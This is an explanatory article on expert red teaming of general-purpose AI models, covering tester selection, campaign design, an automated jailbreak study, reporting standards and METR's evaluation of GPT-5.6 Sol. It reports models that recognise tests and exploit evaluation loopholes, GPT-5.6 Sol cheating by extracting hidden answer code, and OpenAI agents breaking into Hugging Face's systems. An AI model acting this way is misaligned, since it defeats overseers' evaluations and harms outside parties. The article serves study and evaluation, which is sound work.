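# Expert red teaming of general-purpose AI models: what it finds, what it costs and how its reports are made

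## What red teaming is and who does it

Red teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws, dangerous abilities or potential for misuse, in which testers act as an adversary or a critical user would. For example, a biologist might spend a week testing whether a chatbot would help with a dangerous experiment, or a security specialist might try to get around the chatbot's trained refusals. The practice is much older than AI, and much of the term's meaning changed when people applied it to AI.

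### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. The modern usage comes from the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes the colour red to this association with the Soviet Union. The simulations were meant to find flaws in a plan early by having one's own people think like the enemy. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up permanent red team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

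Computer security adopted the more practical part of the idea. The US National Security Agency had red teams probing classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the US standards body NIST, which defines a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". The authorization comes from the system's owner, and written rules of engagement set out what the team may touch.

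The definition is looser for AI. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 US executive order that called AI red teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order's examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as deliberate misuse, so a red teamer may report a fault that no attacker would exploit. For instance, outside testers of the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, even though nobody had attacked it.

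The security and AI communities still work largely apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. The AI papers all did, but they left out stages that security teams treat as routine, such as agreeing terms before the work starts. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, want the two fields to merge. They also note that a small code change often fixes a vulnerability in ordinary software, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. A developer can block the example a red teamer reports without fixing the underlying weakness.

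### The model, its safeguards and its system card

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) adopts the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which describes a model that "displays significant generality". Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the most familiar examples, but models that handle images or sound qualify too. This breadth is the main reason developers turned to red teaming, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of a general-purpose model.

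The model is also only part of what a customer uses. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the model, meaning the trained core, from the system, which also includes the interface, data inputs and surrounding software. Safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, can be part of the model itself, like trained refusal, or part of the system around it, like filters. The safety document for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes filters that screen the written request, any picture the user uploads, and the finished image before the user sees it. Developers may also monitor use and act against accounts.

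The same testers can reach opposite results on different versions of a model. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model is able to do, while testing the finished product shows what an ordinary user could get out of it. Both are worth knowing, but a report that omits which version the team tested is hard to use.

Most readers learn about red teaming results from the developer rather than the testers, through a system card that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for an image generator, covers the work of outside expert red teamers, the company's evaluations of key risks and its steps to reduce them.

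### What separates it from a benchmark or an audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators put to every model in the same form. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls benchmarking the default method of AI evaluation and notes that most benchmarks for generative AI score single question-and-answer exchanges, with no follow-up. Fixed questions let evaluators compare models and let anyone repeat the test, but they cover only what the test's makers thought to ask. A red teamer can follow up on an odd answer, switch languages or drop a line of questioning that leads nowhere.

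Because red teamers choose what to ask, two teams will not ask the same things, so finding twelve flaws in one model and five in another does not show that the second is safer. Finding a flaw also does not show how often it occurs. For Schwartz and colleagues, red teaming is for identifying failures, and field testing is for determining how far they occur in regular use. In practice, the results of one method can be used in another. OpenAI, for example, has used prompts from its red teamers as seeds for automated tests, which it can run again on later models.

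An audit checks a system against an existing standard. The closest method in Schwartz and colleagues' comparison is verification and validation, which checks, for example, whether a system sorts content as its vendor claims. An auditor can conclude that a product meets or fails the standard, but a red team that finds nothing can report only that it found nothing. The value of that result depends on how long and how well the team looked.

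Public debate has begun to blur the differences between auditing, red teaming and expert review. In autumn 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to independent outside auditors. Yet according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for outside evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Until those standards are settled, much of what is called an AI audit will be closer to red teaming or expert review.

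### Experts, crowds and users

Cebrian and colleagues sort reports of AI risks by where they come from, and the division is a useful one.

An expert group is a small set of testers chosen for specialist knowledge of a field or of AI evaluation. For example, before OpenAI released its o1 models, scientists tested how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments and handle laboratory safety.

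A crowd exercise is an organised event or paid task in which many people, mostly without specialist knowledge, test a model under the same rules. The best-known took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, where more than 2,000 people tested models from leading developers.

Community reporting covers the faults that users find and share on their own initiative, on forums such as Reddit and Discord or directly with the developer. OpenAI let a limited number of people use its image generator DALL·E 2 from April 2022, and its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* mentions problems that these early users flagged. Much of this sharing does not look like reporting. Cebrian and colleagues cite a collection of over 1,400 "jailbreak" prompts, texts meant to get a model past its safeguards, that circulated in online communities between December 2022 and December 2023, and many of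 the people who shared them presumably wanted to use them.

Expert groups, crowd exercises and community reporting overlap, since a security professional can also join a public event. They differ more reliably in who chooses the testers and what they test. The organiser of an expert group picks the testers and usually the areas they examine. The organiser of a crowd exercise sets the tasks and rules but has less control over who takes part. In community reporting, nobody picks the people or the questions.

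### Two meanings of "expert"

Ahmad and colleagues describe suitable outside testers as people with expertise in "adversarial testing or relevant domain knowledge". These are two different skills. Domain knowledge lets a virologist, lawyer or physician tell whether an answer is correct and whether it would matter in the real world. Adversarial skill is the ability to make a model do what its developer trained it not to do.

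A group may have subject expertise but lack skill at attacking models, or the reverse. Virologists who cannot get past a model's refusals are likely to understate the risk, because they may conclude that the model is harmless when it is only refusing to answer. Skilled attackers who know no virology are likely to overstate the risk, because they may extract pages of confident text and report a grave danger, although a specialist would see at once that the text is wrong.

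Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when an exercise covers psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists when it covers weapons. Majumdar and colleagues report that most red teamers employed by developers have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. This gap in expertise becomes harder to close as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues observe that testers need more knowledge to judge the output of a more capable model, and more effort to get harmful output from a more robust one. Readers therefore need to know which experts took part before they can tell what a report means by "expert red teaming".

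### Who employs the testers

Testers differ in their relationship to the developer as well as in skill. The developer's own staff can start earliest and see the most. Ahmad and colleagues recommend internal teams for the first stages of a campaign, and for work that legal concerns or trade secrets would prevent outsiders from doing. The drawback is that internal testers are judging their employer's product.

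Paid outsiders include individual specialists and firms that sell testing as a service. Their distance from the developer can reduce conflicts of interest, but firms that hope for another contract still have a financial interest. Anthropic, for example, directly funds the evaluation work of the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group.

State institutes get their money from governments rather than developers. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in November 2023. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one, after two name changes, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Public funding does not guarantee access to models, however. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test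 Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. By contrast, the AI Act gives the European Union's AI Office the power to request documents and conduct evaluations, and companies that do not comply can be fined.

The remaining group is independent researchers whom the developer does not pay. They range from academics and hobbyists to well-funded nonprofits. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it does take model access and free usage from the companies. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Unpaid testers can still have a stake in the work. Ahmad and colleagues list testers' early access to a model among the risks of red teaming, because it can give them an unfair head start in their own research or business.

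### From 2022 to 2026

OpenAI dates its outside red teaming of leading models to DALL·E 2. It invited 23 external researchers to test the model in February 2022, before release, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. The DEF CON event followed in 2023, and the British and American institutes opened that November. In 2026 some outside testers began working inside the companies. In March, METR published an account of the three weeks one of its staff had spent testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. That summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and pressure for outside scrutiny grew. Anthropic and OpenAI then took in embedded evaluators, outside evaluators who work within the developer with access to internal code, documents and staff. Six METR employees work this way at Anthropic,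 according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November. The terms look tighter than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

People who work on red teaming disagree about how much weight to give each kind of tester. Some think experts should lead, because only specialists know where to look for a truly dangerous answer and can recognise one. Others trust crowds and user communities more, because people with many different languages, habits and purposes find faults that a small panel misses. Sceptics say that red teaming of any kind proves less than its reports suggest.

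## How an expert exercise is set up, run and written up

OpenAI uses the word "campaign" for a testing effort with a defined scope, such as one model or one kind of problem. In their white paper on external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues divide a campaign into four steps. The organiser first picks testers to suit the goals, then decides which versions of the model they will get. Next, the organiser gives them an interface, instructions and a format for their notes, and finally analyses the results and uses them to build further tests. Most of these choices are made before testing starts, and each one prevents testers from finding some flaws.

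### Choosing what to test

A campaign starts with threat modelling: listing possible harms and deciding which matter most. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area of testing with a question or hypothesis about who might cause harm and who might suffer it. In medicine, for instance, testers might ask whether the model has become over-confident or invents more citations than before. If the model can browse the web or run code, they might ask what new risks those tools bring.

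OpenAI's staff make the first selection of areas to test, because they have seen the early test results and know where they expect the model to have improved. They also consider past policy problems and likely uses. Priorities can differ a lot between models. For GPT-4, OpenAI concentrated on natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. Outside testers can later add to the list or refine it.

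The developer's expectations therefore influence which harms testers look for. If nobody at the company foresees a harm, nobody recruits a specialist in it, and testers will find it only by chance while looking for something else. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest relying on existing benchmarks in areas where those are good enough. This saves the experts' time, but it also means that no expert takes a fresh look at those areas.

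### Recruiting the testers

Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying the group by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and, by their own account, had expertise in 26 fields, from chemistry and law to steganography (hiding messages inside other data). This coverage was broad but thin, since 26 fields and 45 languages make 1,170 possible pairings, and most of those probably had no tester.

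OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that the choice of testers "introduces some biases". Their backgrounds probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics and values.

People who do red teaming as a day job can differ a lot from such a panel. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's red teaming experience. One problem the interviews revealed was that subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is, especially as some participants recruited others from their own networks, but it is what one would expect if testers mostly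 notice harms they already know something about.

### Choosing the model version

Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access, which the following table summarises.

| Version the testers get | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do, and what later training should address | How the finished product will behave, or the full extent of the model's abilities |
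| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and which abilities later training has added | How safe the version that customers get will be |
| Before release, with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system | Whether filters and other outer defences hold as well | The effect of monitoring and policy enforcement that exist only in the live product |
| After release | How the whole product behaves, including monitoring and enforcement | Any problem before users have had access to it |

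Testing a model without safeguards (the first row) may not reveal the worst it could do. An early version usually lacks both the training that makes a model refuse and the later training that makes it useful, so testers may find it clumsy and underestimate it. A version without safeguards is also not always available, and the developer may have to prepare one specially.

Timing also matters, because findings from an early version can be obsolete by release, while testing a nearly finished one leaves the developer little time to act. OpenAI dealt with this by giving its GPT-4o testers a series of versions between March and June 2024. Ten people started on an early version that could handle only single exchanges, so faults that build up over a long conversation could not have appeared in that phase. Thirty then tested a version with early safeguards, and 65 tested later candidates in longer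 conversations. In the last phase, 65 people used the near-final model in real time in the iPhone app.

### Instructions and interface

The testers then receive instructions, which may describe the model and its safeguards, list the priority areas, and explain how to use the interface and record results. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often keeps the instructions open-ended and lets testers explore. More structured exercises set the areas to test and the threat models in advance.

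The interface also affects how testers work. An API, which lets other software connect to the model, allows testers to send many prompts automatically, but it suits people who can program. The consumer product is closest to what ordinary users will experience. OpenAI also has feedback platforms that display several answers side by side, with set questions about them. These produce tidy data, but Ahmad and colleagues note that an interface like ChatGPT's leaves more room for exploration than one that directs testers to specific tasks.

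### What happens when the instructions change

Earlier reviews of red teaming had looked at methods of attack and paid little attention to what organisers tell their testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, set out to fill this gap. They collected 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identified 13 dimensions along which instructions vary. Four of these concern the text itself, namely how narrowly it names the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine describe the exercise around it:

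- the testers' expertise
- the system under test and how testers reach it
- rules about what testers may do
- the tester's role in the workflow
- how someone evaluates the results
- the format for submissions
- limits on time or number of attempts
- whether testers work at the same time
- incentives

Exercises differed widely in their instructions and in how much time testers had. In one, the instruction was simply to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single field, such as medicine. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and testers had from thirty minutes to two weeks.

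For their experiment, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 instruction sets. The least detailed version named only the kind of harm, such as physical harm. The middle version named a subtype, such as loss of life, and the most detailed version added one specific way of causing it.

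An AI agent then replaced the human testers. It wrote 100 attack prompts for each instruction set and refined them with an existing automated method. The researchers ran the prompts against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded each answer on a ten-point scale, and a grade of six or more counted as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under such a rule.

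| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The overall success rate recovered at the highest level of detail only because the rate for psychological harm rose, from 16.0% at the middle level to 22.7%. For harm to autonomy and physical harm, the rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. On GLM-5.2, one of the five targets, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, and the two more specific versions only about 5%. Feffer and colleagues think explicit requests triggered refusals that vaguer ones avoided.

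Instruction length was the strongest predictor in the statistical analysis. The researchers tentatively suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful context, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. Examples and definitions had opposite effects, although both make a vague goal more concrete. An example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may draw attention to a boundary and trigger a refusal.

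Changing the target model shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31 on average, and changing the kind of harm shifted them by about 1.24. Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise looks for matters nearly as much as which model it tests. That is a fair reading of the two numbers, but models may have better defences against some harms than others, and that difference would have little to do with wording. Together, all the factors in the analysis explained only about a tenth of the variation in results.

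The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues controlled in the experiment, than for length, examples and definitions, which they only recorded afterwards. If one version of an original had examples, they all did, and the same goes for definitions. With just five originals, the apparent effects of examples and definitions could come from some other difference between, say, Meta's wording and KAIST's. It helps that the main patterns held when a more advanced model, which the paper does not name, served as attacker or target.

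No human testers took part, which is a bigger limitation for expert red teaming because nobody knows whether the results carry over to experts. An AI agent works from the text it receives, but an experienced virologist may skim the instructions and follow her own hunches, in which case the wording would matter less. The wording could also matter more, if experts feel obliged to test only what they agreed to cover. Feffer and colleagues intend their simulations to prompt studies with people, not to replace them.

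### Testing and keeping records

OpenAI asked its GPT-4o testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards as OpenAI developed them. The testers covered subjects including fraud, copyright, political bias and users' tendency to treat the model as a person.

This stage has recently become harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a tester may find no problems partly because the test was obvious.

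For each finding, OpenAI's testers usually record the prompt and the model's answer, or the whole conversation. They assign a category and a severity, for example low, medium or high, and add notes on how they chose the rating. Other people need these notes to check the rating. One chemist might rate an answer "high" because it corrects a mistake that beginners make, while another might give the same rating because the subject sounds alarming, without describing any way in which the model helps.

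The form used to report findings limits what testers can convey. A single prompt and answer is enough to document one bad reply, but it is a poor way to describe a problem that develops over forty exchanges or involves other software. Ahmad and colleagues expect that documentation will have to change as models take on more complex work. The form also omits attempts that found nothing, unless the organiser asks testers to log them.

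### From findings to automated tests

The next step is adjudication, which means deciding whether a finding is valid and how serious it is. At OpenAI, staff check whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the model's answer violates it. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave. Some findings do not involve harmful content. For example, testers may report that the model works less well for some groups of people.

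Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The company decides, so it may treat a problem that worries the experts as intended behaviour. Their white paper calls for thresholds from outside the company and ways to hold developers to account for the risks testers find. Someone must also have the time and authority to act on a valid finding. Ren and colleagues trace many of the problems described in their interviews to resistance and inertia within organisations.

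Once staff have sorted the findings, they can turn some into automated tests, using the testers' prompts as a starting point. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many similar prompts. A second program then checked whether the language model that prepares requests for the image generator refused the unacceptable ones or rewrote them sufficiently. Findings can also lead to tests of a specific ability. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI built tests of whether it could encode a passage that another model could read.

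These tests are easy to repeat on every new version, which is useful because a product can change soon after the experts finish. But they cover only variations on problems already found. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers can produce many examples but have tended to repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that do not work. A pass therefore shows only that an old problem has not come back in a form the test detects, and the developer still needs people to explore the model for new ones.

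### How one finding became a safeguard

GPT-4o is supposed to speak in one of a few preset voices, which OpenAI created with voice actors, but it occasionally imitates its user's voice. In a recording that OpenAI published with the system card, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

The testers could find this problem because the chosen version and interface let them speak to the model and hear it answer from the first phase onwards. Text-only testing could not have revealed it, nor could any benchmark for written answers.

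OpenAI had two concerns about the finding. A model that can copy voices might help with fraud or impersonation. Even when nobody intends harm, users expect the assistant to keep the voice they chose. OpenAI therefore decided that the model should use only its preset voices.

OpenAI added two safeguards. It trained the model on examples in which the correct answer used a preset voice. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and blocks the output if the voice does not match the preset one.

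OpenAI then tested the classifier. It caught every real deviation, both in English and in other languages (a recall of 1.0). Of its alarms, 96% were correct in English and 95% in other languages (its precision). OpenAI admits that the system may cut off more conversations than necessary when people are not speaking English.

These are OpenAI's own results on its own samples, and its claim to catch 100% covers only "meaningful" deviations from the chosen voice. GPT-4o can still slip into another voice, and OpenAI relies on the classifier to end the conversation when that happens. The red teamers' many voices and accents also helped OpenAI build tests of whether the model works equally well for different speakers.

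### What a report needs if others are to rely on it

Readers can't tell which model version was tested or how hard the testers tried unless the report says so. They need to know the exact version, the testers' level of access and which safeguards were active. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), some developers have published results only for models with safeguards in place. Such results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

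Readers also need to know how many hours the testers spent and what their instructions were. Feffer and colleagues say an attack success rate can't be interpreted without those instructions. If the instructions are too sensitive to publish, they suggest describing them along their 13 dimensions.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI gave a score of 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, the same as the older o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains that OpenAI had asked the models to pick one right answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which models must pick all the right answers. On that version, o3 scored higher than o1, with 44% against 35%.

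Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether a score is worrying. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and it scored somewhat higher on each chemistry and biology test. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, but it is far more informative about the risk than a comparison with earlier models.

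A report should also include null results, meaning searches that found nothing. If it lists only problems, readers cannot tell which areas the testers searched without finding any and which they never tested.

### Reporting standards

In August 2025, after consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard that serves as a checklist for some of this. It has 28 questions in six groups, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Several would suit a red teaming report just as well, including how far human graders agreed, how much time there was to interpret the results before release, whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation, and what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a state AI institute, and printing that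 body's statement in the report.

The first version covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and leaves out red teaming and controlled studies of human performance. It concerns the quality of the reporting rather than the quality of the tests, so a developer could fill in every field about a badly designed test.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their procedure is a decent model of adjudication. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately, all three authors then discussed the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing fully how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and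 stating what would prove the conclusions wrong. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, which were among the most detailed at the time.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, suggests that the problem is general. In 96.5% of cases, the publisher had left out at least one basic piece of information that others would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported results for the same pair, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold about half the time.

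These figures all describe benchmarks, which are easier to document than open-ended probing because the questions are fixed. Red teaming reports are unlikely to be more complete, but nobody seems to have checked. Organisers still largely decide for themselves what to disclose.

### Four kinds of report

The results of expert testing can appear in a developer's system card, an evaluator's own report, a state institute's report or a review of the whole field. Their authors differ in what they can see and what they are free to write.

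**System cards** come from the company that built the model. Its staff know how the model was trained, what safeguards it has and everything the testing found, and can explain what they changed in response, as OpenAI did with the voice problem. But they also choose which findings to include. The GPT-4o card describes its list of risks as illustrative, not exhaustive.

**An evaluator's own report** gives an outsider's account of the testing. METR (2026) published one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails and to the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model generates before answering. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

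METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR works this out by giving a model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the length is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model can keep working.

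GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published the result under three different rules for counting attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
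| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows, and there is a case for each rule. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could achieve by any means might count at least some of it as success. Leaving the cheating attempts out is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

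METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond others in software and research work. METR also thinks the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the wording may have influenced this result too. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, readers would not have known how much that figure depended on one decision about scoring. METR's estimates usually have wide margins of error too. For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

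**A state institute's report** can draw on details that developers share with the institute but do not publish, so the institute may be able to vouch for evidence that ordinary readers cannot see. The report should make clear what kind of test the institute ran. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes between expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level, tests of how likely it is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether it helps people do a task better than they would with, say, an internet search. A model could do well in the expert assessment and still be little help to a beginner who does not know what to ask.

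**Consensus reviews** assess existing research. The best-known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Specialists in each subject comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior academic advisers, representatives of companies and civil society, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran the secretariat.

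"Consensus" is a slightly misleading word for the result. The writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", and Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content. The country panel gives only technical feedback. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments behind it. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

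This process is good at catching claims that go further than their sources, because many people with different interests read the drafts. It is less able to correct flaws in the sources themselves. For example, the 2026 edition notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The reviewers could check that the companies had announced this. To judge how good the tests were, they would have needed the versions, instructions and scoring rules that the companies' reports often leave out.

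## The case for relying on expert groups

The developers and institutes that favour expert testing want specialists to lead on the most serious risks, but not to do all the testing. Cebrian and colleagues, two of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, write that expert groups offer "unparalleled depth and rigour", though they also want supervisors to hear from crowds and users.

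The argument for relying on expert groups is that they know which harms are plausible and can tell a correct, dangerous answer from a wrong one stated confidently. They can also build tests that need specialist facilities, and developers and governments can trust them with secret material.

### Knowing which harms are plausible

A general-purpose model can go wrong in more ways than anyone can check, so someone has to choose the few that deserve weeks of testing. Past incidents are a poor guide to the worst harms, because most of those have never happened. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for governments: acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Specialists know how similar harms come about without AI, which gives testers a starting point, though it doesn't remove the dilemma.

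Different harms call for different specialists. Majumdar and colleagues would have technical teams look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, and ethicists for problems with the model's values. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) lists some of the company's partners, including Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. If a model drafted a leaflet with the wrong deadline for postal votes, most testers would probably note a factual error, but an election specialist might recognise a familiar way of keeping people from voting.

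Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing OpenAI's image generators found a type of request that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch. Open-ended testing of DALL·E 3 later exposed gaps in the safeguards against sexual content, self-harm imagery and pictures that could mislead the public. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers most useful when a product is so new that nobody knows what a good benchmark would measure.

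These findings show that invited testers can catch real gaps in time for the developer to fix them. They are weaker evidence that subject knowledge helps, because getting past a filter mainly takes adversarial skill, which many ordinary users also have. Only a direct comparison could show whether a crowd would have found the same gaps.

### Telling a correct answer from a convincing one

Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so a reader who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell which. The scientists who tested OpenAI's o1 models had to judge laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Anyone can check that a protocol lists its materials and numbers its steps, but only a scientist can judge whether the experiment would work and whether the instructions go beyond what any textbook contains.

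Those judgments can change the assessment of risk. If the protocol would fail, it might waste an attacker's time. If it is correct but appears in standard textbooks, the model has added little. A correct answer is worrying when it supplies something the reader would have struggled to find or work out, and a layperson could easily mistake such an answer for one that is wrong or widely available.

OpenAI also wanted to know the models' limitations, because people may rely on bad scientific advice when the stakes are high. A protocol with a serious error could injure a student who follows it, even though it is useless to an attacker, so the same expert review can reveal risks from bad advice as well as from misuse.

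Ahmad and colleagues offer the o1 work as an example of what domain knowledge adds, but they do not measure how often other testers would have misjudged the same protocols. Controlled trials would be needed to find out whether a beginner could carry out a protocol that a scientist judges sound.

### Two early tests written by specialists

Specialists can also put some of their knowledge into tests that others can run without them. Cebrian and colleagues give two benchmarks from 2024 as examples.

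The first is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions written by a consortium of academics and technical consultants. It estimates how much a model knows that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Asking about weapons directly would have meant publishing dangerous questions and their answers, so the specialists used proxies, which are questions about related knowledge that is safer to publish. This assumes that a model that knows a lot about the surrounding subject probably knows more of the dangerous parts too. Choosing good proxies takes expertise, because the writers must understand the dangerous material to judge what is close to it.

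A high score is only indirect evidence of danger, since a model may know the facts and still be unable to guide anyone through a practical task. A low score can mislead too. The WMDP paper also covers "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. If a developer removed only what the proxy questions cover, the score would fall, but the model might still know the more dangerous material.

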